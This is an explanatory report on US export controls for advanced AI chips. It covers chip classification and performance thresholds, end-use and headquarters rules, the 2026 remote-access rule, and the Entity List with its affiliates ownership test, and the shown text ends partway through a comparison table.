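# US export controls on AI chips: end-use and end-user rules, and proposals for new kinds of control

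## How a US export control on an AI chip works

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The main US rules for commercial products, including those with military uses, are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips. These chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, perform very large numbers of multiplications in parallel, and developers use them to train and run AI models.

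The chip controls began as limits on sales to China, and BIS has reworked them several times. In October 2023 it changed the definition of a restricted chip and extended the rules to many more countries. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally withdrew it and put into effect a new one aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centers.

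Since the fall of 2026, US rules have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", though the chips are the same. A footnote in BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attributes the change to Executive Order 14434.

Many export controls depend only on what a product is and where it is going. A seller of AI chips must also consider who will use them and for what, and much of the legal trouble since 2022 has come from these two questions.

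### What a seller has to work out

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the regulations that guides exporters through the rest, starts with facts about the sale. Four matter for almost every chip: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. (A fifth covers conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons proliferation project.) Any one of the four can create a license requirement, even if the other three do not.

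To classify a product, the seller looks it up on the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive products in which each entry has a code. Sellers may classify their own products or ask BIS to do it, but they are responsible for any mistakes they make. Advanced AI chips fall in entry 3A090, and computers that contain them in 4A090. Some chips and computers belong in other entries for other reasons but perform as well as those in 3A090 and 4A090, and BIS marks these with the suffix ".z". This report calls the whole group "covered AI chips". A product that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99, and most such products can be sent to most places without a license.

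Whether a listed item needs a license then depends on where it is going. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, covered AI chips now need a license for export to BIS country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

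Suppose a dealer in California has an order for a thousand Nvidia H100s, data-center chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. If the buyer is in Beijing, the dealer needs a license because of the item and the destination. If the buyer is a German company in Frankfurt, the dealer does not need one on those grounds, but may still need one because of the user or the use. The dealer needs a license if the Frankfurt buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese group, because of a rule on the location of a buyer's headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that this rule applies outside China too. The dealer also needs a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that sellers may not supply without special permission. Since November 19, 2026, the dealer has also needed one if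 it knows that the Frankfurt data center will rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

The second kind of rule consists of end-user controls and end-use controls, which apply in addition to the list-based requirements. In general they can cover any product subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 item, but BIS has written the ones for AI chips to cover specific products.

### Export, reexport and transfer

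The rules also apply to a chip after it has left the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes three events. An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as when the California dealer ships H100s to Singapore. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when the Singapore buyer sends them on to Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user within the same foreign country, such as when the Malaysian owner sells them to another company in Malaysia. All four questions have to be answered separately for each event.

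The definitions close two loopholes. Goods that pass through a country count as exports to their final destination, so a crate shipped to Shenzhen through Singapore is an export to China. An in-country transfer does not require a sale. An owner who puts chips to a new use has made a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks, and may need a license for it.

Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS left deemed exports out of the new license requirement when it created the AI chip controls in 2022. None of the three definitions mentions remote access, which means using a chip's computing power over a network without ever possessing the chip. BIS wrote the November 2026 rule largely to deal with remote access.

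### Measuring a chip

Whether a processor belongs in entry 3A090 depends mostly on a number, its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models repeat this step more than any other. Chip makers usually count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers involved.

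Nvidia rates the H100 at 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. So its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. This is the reason for multiplying by the bit length: a maker cannot change the score just by quoting speed at a different precision. Where the results do differ, the highest one counts. (Nvidia's own brochures give 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers too, on the assumption that the chip can skip a large share of zeros. The control list uses the figure without that shortcut.)

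A second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. The October 2023 rule set these thresholds for the two main paragraphs of 3A090:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
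| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The H100 scores more than three times the top threshold of 4,800. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 4,992, just above the threshold. The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by connecting many small chips that each score below 4,800. The entry does not cover chips that score under 4,800 if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centers, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

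The 2022 version of the entry covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links and the same TPP of 15,832, and lawfully sold it in China. BIS (2023) dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the H800 under the control.

TPP now also measures whole data centers, not only single chips. The November 2026 rule applies to a data center that gives companies from arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. The thousand chips in the Frankfurt order would total 15.8 million TPP.

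### Why US law applies to chips from Taiwan

Nvidia designs its processors in California but has relied on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. An H100 can go from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler and on to a customer in a third country without entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over it, and the EAR contain two tests for foreign-made goods.

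Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled US components or software make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a short list of countries that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A foreign machine worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American components is therefore subject to the EAR if it is shipped to Cuba, but not if it is shipped to Thailand. For some sensitive goods, including certain chip-making machines, BIS has removed the allowance, so any controlled American content can bring them under the EAR.

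This test does little to bring a bare chip from Taiwan under US control, because the American contribution is design software, know-how and factory equipment, and hardly any of that is a physical part of the chip with a price.

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some foreign items based on how they were made. An item can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant that is itself such a product or relies on essential equipment that is. BIS counts testing machines as essential equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets at least one of these conditions, because leading chip factories all use some American tools and chip designers work with American software.

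BIS has several versions of this rule for different goods and countries. The version for advanced computing dates from October 2022 and at first covered chips bound for China. It now applies if the item is a covered AI chip or a related computer or component, and the seller knows that it is going to "any location worldwide", a condition that is always met. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip stays under the EAR after it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

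An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, a distinction BIS stresses. If a Taiwanese company sells a server full of H100s to a Japanese bank, US law governs the sale even though neither party is American, but the sale needs no license unless something about the user or the use triggers one. The same sale to a Brazilian bank has required a license since November 19, 2026. Complying with US rules does not exempt anyone from Taiwanese, Japanese or Brazilian law.

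### Licenses and how BIS decides on them

If a sale needs a license, the seller first looks for a license exception, a standing permission in BIS regulations for sales that meet set conditions. The October 2023 rule created one, Notified Advanced Computing, which allows some sales of less powerful chips after the seller notifies BIS. The November 2026 rule abolished two exceptions and a program for approving data centers in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also allows no exceptions to the new control on rented computing unless BIS provides otherwise. In general, far fewer exceptions are available for license requirements based on the user or the use than for those based on the item and the destination.

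If no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS for a license or gives up the sale. A license may come with conditions, and breaking one is itself a violation. A seller who concludes that no license is needed normally enters the code "NLR" ("no license required") in the government's electronic export system, and by doing so certifies that the conclusion is correct. Sellers must keep records for five years.

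The regulations also set one of three standards for reviewing a license application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, and few applicants try.

The same license requirement can thus amount to paperwork or to something close to a ban. BIS (2022) set a presumption of denial in October 2022 for most applications under its new controls on China. A year later it extended that standard to the other arms-embargoed countries and to companies headquartered there, and set a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a license. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved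 certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips stayed on the control list and still needed a license, but BIS might then allow a sale that it would almost certainly have refused in December. BIS also reviews applications case by case for the five countries it added in November 2026, considering how well each country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement.

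### Knowledge, red flags and the duty to know one's customer

A seller can usually look up an item's classification and destination, but someone else will decide how the chip is eventually used. End-use and end-user controls therefore mostly depend on what the seller knows. The EAR define knowledge broadly. The definition, as quoted in a BIS (2004) notice proposing to revise it, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be so. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. A dealer who suspects that a Malaysian buyer will send its servers to China and deliberately avoids asking can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

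BIS gives sellers a procedure for meeting this standard. They look for red flags, which are signs that something is wrong with the deal, and must inquire about any they find. If the answer removes the concern, they may proceed. Otherwise, they should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a license application. A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject, and BIS can treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm.

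The official list of red flags had 29 entries in January 2026, one of them suspended. Some are old and general, such as a customer who pays cash for something that buyers normally finance, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, or, in BIS's example, a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Later entries deal with the chip trade. One covers a distributor's order for equipment that suppliers normally customize for the final user, when that user can't be identified. Another covers a request to repair or upgrade a machine when there is reason to think it never had the license it needed.

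Without a red flag, a seller ordinarily has no duty to investigate. It may take the customer's statements at face value and repeat them in its own filings. This is reasonable for most trade, since few exporters could afford to investigate every buyer. But a smuggler with a plausible website, a real office and consistent paperwork may give an honest seller no reason to investigate. The rule also protects sellers who would rather not look closely, as long as nothing suspicious reaches them.

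BIS can inform a company directly, by letter or orally, that a particular transaction needs a license, after which the company cannot plead ignorance. It can also require more checking for a whole class of sales, as it did for data centers in November 2026. Sellers of covered AI chips must now obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its own customers, and it is a red flag if the data center cannot or will not supply enough information. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this a duty to know the customer's customer.

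### What the controls are for

In 2022 BIS said the controls were meant to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernization, including nuclear weapons work, and out of surveillance that violates human rights. The 2023 rule kept the military aim and said that AI models trained on advanced chips could be used to design better weapons. By November 2026 the list of dangers also included cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and weaponized disinformation. The press release for the 2026 rule, BIS (2026), also gives a commercial aim, the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes.

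Those two aims are in tension, and the main dispute over chip controls is whether restricting sales protects security or undermines it. Critics argue that when Nvidia may not sell a chip, another company can step in. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. If that is right, the controls cost American firms revenue and give Chinese chip makers a protected home market, while China's military loses little. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone, and that it was making its rules as focused as it could. It gave no estimate in that reply of how quickly Chinese makers could catch up, though the argument depends on it.

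Other commenters complained that the 2022 rule was complex. One argued that few people could follow it in full, so cautious firms would stop lawful sales as well. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but still simplified the calculations for 3A090.

Defenders of the controls argue that training a leading model takes very large numbers of the best chips, so a country limited to fewer or slower ones falls behind, and that even a temporary delay is worth having. BIS made a similar argument in 2023, when companies asked for longer notice before new rules took effect. It said that six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is a persuasive argument against longer notice periods, but it is not evidence that the delay outlasts the incentive the controls give China to build its own industry.

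BIS restricts chips for everyone in China, although its stated worry is the military. The agency gave a reason in 2022 when explaining a related restriction on Americans who help make advanced chips there. Its older rules applied when a person knew of a forbidden use, but China's policy of military-civil fusion, the deliberate merging of civilian and defense industry, made it harder to tell which products were for such a use. By that reasoning, controlling the strongest chips by speed and destination, whatever the buyer says about their purpose, is safer than relying on what the seller knows. It is also hard to tell how chips will be used when the buyer or the computer is outside China.

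## The 2022 and 2023 rules on supercomputers and Chinese-headquartered buyers

Engineers can build a supercomputer from widely available parts. China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors and circuit boards in its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 machines, and US officials came to believe that both computers served work on nuclear explosives. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that created the AI chip controls, describes the case. BIS could restrict the fastest chips with a new list entry, but an entry for ordinary processors would have put much of the world's server trade under license. BIS instead covered ordinary processors with section 744.23 of the EAR, its first end-use control for advanced computing. The section requires a license to supply certain common chips and computers if the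 seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China.

### What counts as a supercomputer

The regulation defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

The limit of 41,600 cubic feet is enough for 400 racks on 6,400 square feet of floor, if each rack measures 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, as in a note to the definition. The volume can include empty space between racks and adjacent floors. BIS explained in 2023 that the definition was meant to cover thousands of processor cores working in parallel at one site over fast links, and that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not qualify.

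The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a builder needs 2,942 of them to reach 100 petaflops. At eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, they fill 92 racks, and the machine would meet the definition even if the racks took up only a quarter of the hall. With the earlier A100, a builder needed about 10,300 chips. Because the threshold is fixed, smaller installations qualify as chips get faster. In October 2023 BIS asked the public whether commercial data centers would increasingly count as supercomputers, and how it could narrow the rule to machines that support foreign government agencies.

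The measure suits scientific computing better than AI. Simulations of explosions or missile flight generally use 64-bit numbers, while developers mostly train AI models using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A thousand H100s reach almost 990 petaflops at 16 bits, but only 67 at 32 bits and 34 at 64 bits, so they do not count as a supercomputer under this rule.

### Parts that normally need no license

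The supercomputer control applies to chips and computers in eight entries of the Commerce Control List. Some of these, such as the chips in entry 3A001, already needed a license for China. The control matters most for entries like 3A991, which includes general-purpose processors, and 4A994, which includes ordinary computers. BIS lists these only for anti-terrorism reasons, so a seller needs a license to send them to Iran or North Korea but normally not to China. The main AI chip entries, 3A090 and 4A090, are not among the eight because they need a license for China anyway.

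The requirement applies if the seller knows, at the time of shipment, that the item will help someone develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair a supercomputer in a covered country, or that it will go into a component of one. The rule also covers indirect routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer. The 2022 text covered only machines in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an update BIS published that January, added Macau, and in October 2023 BIS added the other arms-embargoed countries.

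No license exception was available for supercomputer parts. In 2022, BIS gave the example of a 3A001 chip that a seller could ordinarily send to China as a replacement part without a license, but not if the broken machine was a supercomputer. In 2023, companies asked for permission to keep repairing equipment that had reached China lawfully before the rule. BIS refused, saying it no longer wanted to support the use of that equipment there. It also wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers, because factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts with American technology.

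The supercomputer control covers only items in the eight entries, so it does not cover an EAR99 steel rack or cooling pump. The parts of section 744.23 on chip factories can require a license even for a product that appears on no list. As written in 2022, they covered any item subject to the EAR if the seller knew it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. "Advanced" meant logic chips with non-planar transistors or a production process of 16 or 14 nanometers or less, NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM working memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. One commenter asked BIS to confirm that the rule did not cover clean-room ventilation, chillers and pumps. BIS replied only that it took "an expansive view" of what a plant uses in development and production.

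Even within the eight entries, it is hard to tell what the rule covers. Another commenter pointed out that entry 5A992 could include a standard laptop, which might then need a license if used in a supercomputer. BIS replied that its definition was clear, but it did not exempt the laptop. When a third commenter asked whether standalone data storage counted as a component, BIS contradicted itself in consecutive sentences, saying first that it did not and then that it did.

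### From destination to headquarters

By the fall of 2023, BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and were operating or using data centers abroad that contained such chips. The 2022 license requirement for covered AI chips applied to shipments to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt could buy H100s like any other German customer.

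BIS closed this route with two changes, both effective November 17, 2023. It extended the ordinary license requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in partner groups A:5 or A:6. For the rest of the world, it added a paragraph to section 744.23 that requires a license for a covered AI chip if the seller knows the chip is going to an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

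In Germany or Japan, the headquarters test creates a license requirement where there would otherwise be none. In Saudi Arabia, which is in group D:4, every buyer of an H100 already needed a license, and the test changes the likely decision from approval to denial. BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule worldwide when a company covered by the test is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. A Japanese distributor that sells a Taiwanese-made H100 to a Chinese company's German office therefore needs a US license.

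BIS explained that it added the new paragraph so that companies from arms-embargoed countries could not set up cloud or data servers elsewhere and train AI models on them. It calls the paragraph an end-use control, and its example in the regulation is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider. But the text does not mention training or any other use, so it covers a Chinese-owned carmaker's research laboratory in Stuttgart as well as a Chinese cloud company's data center in Ireland.

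The 2023 rule did not define "headquartered". BIS asked for comments on a definition, and on whether sellers could get the information needed to apply one. For some purposes, BIS did use an ownership test. The February 2025 text of section 744.23, which covers end uses involving supercomputers, advanced-node integrated circuits and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, sets a presumption of approval for end users headquartered in the United States or a partner country, unless an entity headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns a majority of them. A seller can often check majority ownership in a company register. It may be harder to tell where a group is headquartered if its founders live in Shenzhen, its holding company is in the Cayman Islands and its managers work in Singapore.

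### The older military rules

Before 2022 the nearest equivalents were sections 744.21 and 744.22 of the EAR. BIS introduced section 744.21, the military end-use rule, for China in 2007 and extended it to military end users there in 2020. A military end use is the incorporation of an item into a weapon or other military product, or any support for the operation, maintenance, development or production of one. Military end users include armed forces, national police, government intelligence bodies and anyone whose activities are meant to support military end uses. Section 744.22, in force since March 2021, applies to military-intelligence organizations and covers every item subject to the EAR.

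Both rules require the seller to know of a military connection. The supercomputer control does not. A Chinese weather bureau's computer counts if it is fast enough, which reflects BIS's worry about military-civil fusion. The main rules compared as follows at the end of 2023:

| Rule | Trigger | Products | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.21 | Military use or user | For China, a set list that includes 3A991 and 4A994 | China, Russia and four other countries |
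| § 744.22 | Military-intelligence use or user | Everything subject to the EAR | The same six, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |
| § 744.23, supercomputers | Use in a machine above the threshold | Chips and computers in eight entries | Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| § 744.23, chip plants | Use at a plant that makes advanced chips | Everything subject to the EAR | Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
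| § 744.23, headquarters | Buyer or ultimate parent based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Covered AI chips | Countries where the destination alone requires no license |

### Four shipments in December 2023

Suppose the dealer in California had an order for a thousand H100s in December 2023, a month after the headquarters test took effect. The rules would apply differently depending on the buyer.

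If the buyer was a German university, the dealer needed no license, because Germany is a partner country, the university had no parent in China, and the supercomputer control applied only to machines in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The dealer would have needed no license even if the university had ordered five thousand H100s and built a computer well above 100 petaflops.

If the buyer was the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, the dealer needed a license and almost certainly would not have received one. This was true even if the subsidiary ordered the same chips as the university, for the same building, and wanted them for something as harmless as forecasting the weather for wind farms. On November 16 the dealer could have shipped them without a license. The license exception for Notified Advanced Computing might have covered slower chips, but the H100 is a data-center chip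 far too fast to qualify.

The dealer again needed no license if the buyer was a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia, because Malaysia was not in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 and the data center was not Chinese. The data center could have rented all thousand chips to a company in Beijing. A commenter had warned BIS that Chinese users could get around the supercomputer control by renting computing power abroad. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do, though it later read section 744.23 as covering some rented computing. The dealer would have needed a license in December 2023 if it knew the data center planned to send the servers themselves on to China.

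The remaining order contained no H100s. A company in Tianjin was building a computer with a peak of 120 petaflops and wanted several thousand ordinary server processors from entry 3A991. The dealer could sell the same processors to a Chinese bank without a license. If it knew about the computer, however, it needed a license to sell them to the Tianjin company, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Section 744.23 would not have applied to a 90-petaflop machine. The military end-use rule might still have applied if the dealer knew that the builder worked for the armed forces, since 3A991 is on that rule's product list for China. The racks and pumps in the same shipment were EAR99 and outside the supercomputer control, but the dealer would have needed a license for them too if the builder was on the Entity List.

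### What a seller can know

In each of these cases the seller's duty depends on what it knows when the goods leave, and most of what a seller knows about a distant buyer comes from the buyer. In 2022 BIS advised sellers to look beyond a customer's statement and weigh any other information they could find. If a reseller had not yet found a final customer, BIS recommended but did not require that the seller get the reseller's written promise either to report the end user later or to apply for any license itself. In 2023 BIS added red flags to its guidance, including customers known to make equipment for companies in arms-embargoed countries that work on supercomputers, and customers who have said they intend to build a supercomputer there.

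Red flags of this kind help with buyers who talk openly about their plans, but do little about buyers who lie or whose plans change. An operator in China can buy a machine below the threshold and then add parts from other suppliers until it passes 100 petaflops. A commenter who raised this problem thought sellers might end up collecting statements from every computer installation in China, of any size, for every sale, and asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputer sites instead. BIS answered that it did not expect statements from every computer user. Sellers had to evaluate the information that reached them in the normal course of business, and BIS would keep adding supercomputer organizations to the Entity List. BIS was therefore relying on its own ability to find and name buyers who conceal what they are doing.

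A change of use after delivery is still an in-country transfer, a term BIS reads broadly enough that it can cover handing an item to another company for repair or storage. But any duty to get a license falls on people in China, where US officials have little chance of seeing what happens. If the original seller had no reason to suspect anything, it has broken no rule. Section 744.23 did not itself provide for any inspection or report after delivery.

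BIS could have made uncertainty count against the seller, as it did for chip factories. A seller of chip-making tools, materials, software or technology needs a license if it knows they will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant but does not know whether the plant makes advanced ones. When BIS put similar wording into its restrictions on Americans who support Chinese chip plants, commenters objected that the agency had never shifted the burden of proof this way before. BIS pointed to a rule on missile parts that had worked the same way for about 19 years. The approach is workable for chip-making tools, which have few customers, all of them known to the industry. Applied to server processors, it would require sellers to investigate banks, hospitals and universities across China, and most of the burden would fall on harmless trade.

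The headquarters test is simpler for sellers to apply, because a company's parent is usually easier to discover than its intentions and changes less often. But the test blocks sales to Chinese-owned firms that have nothing to do with AI or the military, and it allows sales to a Malaysian data center that works entirely for Chinese customers.

### The case for a rule based on use

The best argument for controlling uses is that nobody can list every product that matters. The Tianhe machines ran on general-purpose processors, and a speed threshold low enough to include those would also have included office servers. A rule based on use doesn't restrict a bank's order for such processors, but it covers the same processors when they are going into a weapons laboratory's computer. It also covers parts that did not exist when BIS wrote it, as long as they fall within the broad entries. One commenter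 asked BIS to exempt EAR99 products and those listed only for anti-terrorism reasons from its China-focused rules on foreign-made goods, arguing that foreign manufacturers would otherwise design American content out of their products. BIS refused, saying that many of these items matter whatever their technical level.

Another commenter argued that Chinese military systems mostly rely on older chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but maintained that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. The disagreement matters for section 744.23, because restricting ordinary American processors achieves little if Chinese ones can do the same job.

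BIS expected the supercomputer control to produce only five license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new entries on AI chips and computers. The estimate could be low because the rule deters sellers. A dealer who learns that an order is for a supercomputer has little reason to apply for a license, because applications face a presumption of denial. The estimate could also be low because sellers rarely find out what their customers are building.

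## The Entity List and the suspended rule on affiliates

BIS publishes several lists of buyers it distrusts, and sellers check their customers against them. The most important is the Entity List, which BIS created in 1997 for buyers linked to the spread of nuclear weapons and has since widened to cover threats to national security and foreign policy in general. It now includes more than 3,000 companies, according to *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation of the Chinese server maker Inspur.

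### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who is listed. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury, and Commerce chairs it. BIS described the process in a September notice in the Federal Register (2025). The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list. BIS does not have to invite public comment before changing the list. A listed company can ask in writing for its entry to be removed or changed.

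Each entry states which products need a license and how BIS will review applications. For many Chinese technology companies, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, and BIS either denies every application or starts from a presumption of denial. Some entries also carry a numbered footnote that extends US law to more foreign-made goods. BIS has attached footnote 4 to companies that it links to Chinese supercomputers or military AI.

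A seller needs a license if a listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. Unlike the headquarters test, this requirement applies regardless of what the seller knows, although BIS considers the seller's knowledge when it sets a penalty.

The Military End-User List is narrower than the Entity List. It names companies that BIS has found to be military end users under section 744.21, and it requires a license only for the products listed under that section, which exclude EAR99 goods. The list is not meant to be complete, and a seller who knows that an unlisted Chinese customer is a military end user needs a license for the same products.

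### A listed parent and its unlisted subsidiaries

BIS has traditionally applied a listing to the named company and to any part of it that is not legally distinct, such as a branch office in the same country. Sellers can supply a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS lists it too. A sales office in another country could also fall outside the listing. In BIS's example, the Malaysian sales office of a company listed under China was not covered unless BIS had listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

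The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Inspur Group on March 2, 2023, in a round of 37 additions (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2023). The group was then the world's third-largest supplier of data-center servers, and its subsidiary on the Chinese stock market had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* (2023). Within days, investors were asking Nvidia and AMD about their dealings with Inspur. AMD said it was seeking clarification, and chip companies were trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries.

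BIS listed six of Inspur's subsidiaries on March 25, 2025, a little over two years after it listed the parent company. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it listed them because they had acquired or tried to acquire American products for supercomputer projects for the Chinese government or military. The entry for one of them, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, includes eight other names and 19 addresses. On the day of the listing, Reuters could not establish whether Nvidia and AMD had kept supplying the subsidiaries (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*).

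In those two years the gap mattered less for covered AI chips than for other hardware, because covered chips came under the China license requirement and, from November 2023, the headquarters test. Exporters often needed no license to ship ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment to an unlisted subsidiary.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced its legal-distinctness test with an ownership test, the Affiliates Rule. A foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties falls under the same restrictions as its owners, even if BIS has never listed it. Direct and indirect stakes both count, and BIS adds up the stakes of different listed owners. The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and part of the Treasury's sanctions list.

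Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns 50 percent of a server assembler in Malaysia. The listed company's indirect stake in the assembler is 25 percent, but the assembler is still covered, because BIS treats the holding company as listed and then applies the same test to the assembler. BIS gives the same answer in guidance quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* compares the method to a light switch, because each company in the chain is either covered or not. In a chain of five 50 percent stakes, the last company would still be covered, even though the listed company's economic interest in it would be about 3 percent.

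Suppose two listed companies own 30 and 25 percent of the assembler, and unlisted investors own the rest. The assembler is covered because the listed companies hold 55 percent between them. If their entries differ, the strictest terms apply, regardless of which company has the larger stake. The 30 percent owner might need a license only for products on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review, while the 25 percent owner needs one for everything, with a presumption of denial. Sellers would have to apply the 25 percent owner's terms to the assembler.

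If one listed company owns 49 percent of the assembler and no other owner is listed, the assembler is not automatically covered. Because BIS counts ownership and not control, this holds even if the listed company chooses the directors. BIS does treat a large minority stake as a red flag, and the seller should check that the goods are not meant for the listed owner. The committee can also list the assembler by name.

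The 50 percent threshold can produce odd results further down a chain of ownership. The law firm Davis Polk gives the example of a listed company A that owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, while B owns the other 60 percent of C. A's economic interest in C is about 69 percent (0.49 × 60 + 40). Under the Treasury's method, C is not covered, because A owns less than 50 percent of B and B's stake in C is therefore not counted. Davis Polk thinks BIS would probably follow the same method. If A owned 50 percent of B, both B and C would be covered.

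Sellers often don't know exact ownership shares. The rule added Red Flag 29 for sellers who know that a customer has a listed owner but cannot find out how much it owns. They must obtain a license, unless an exception applies, and explain in the application what checks they made. A confirmed stake of 49 percent can be easier for a seller to deal with than a smaller stake whose size the seller cannot determine.

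### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions. OFAC blocks the property of the people and companies on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, and Americans may not deal with them without permission. It also treats a company as blocked if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it. Since its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), OFAC has added separate owners' stakes together, so a company is blocked if two blocked owners hold 25 percent each. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* explains that OFAC's earlier guidance on the Russia sanctions did not combine stakes.

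The consequences differ more than the arithmetic:

| List | What a listing restricts | 50 percent rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Supply of the products in the entry, often everything subject to the EAR | Suspended |
| Military End-User List (BIS) | Supply of a set list of products | Suspended |
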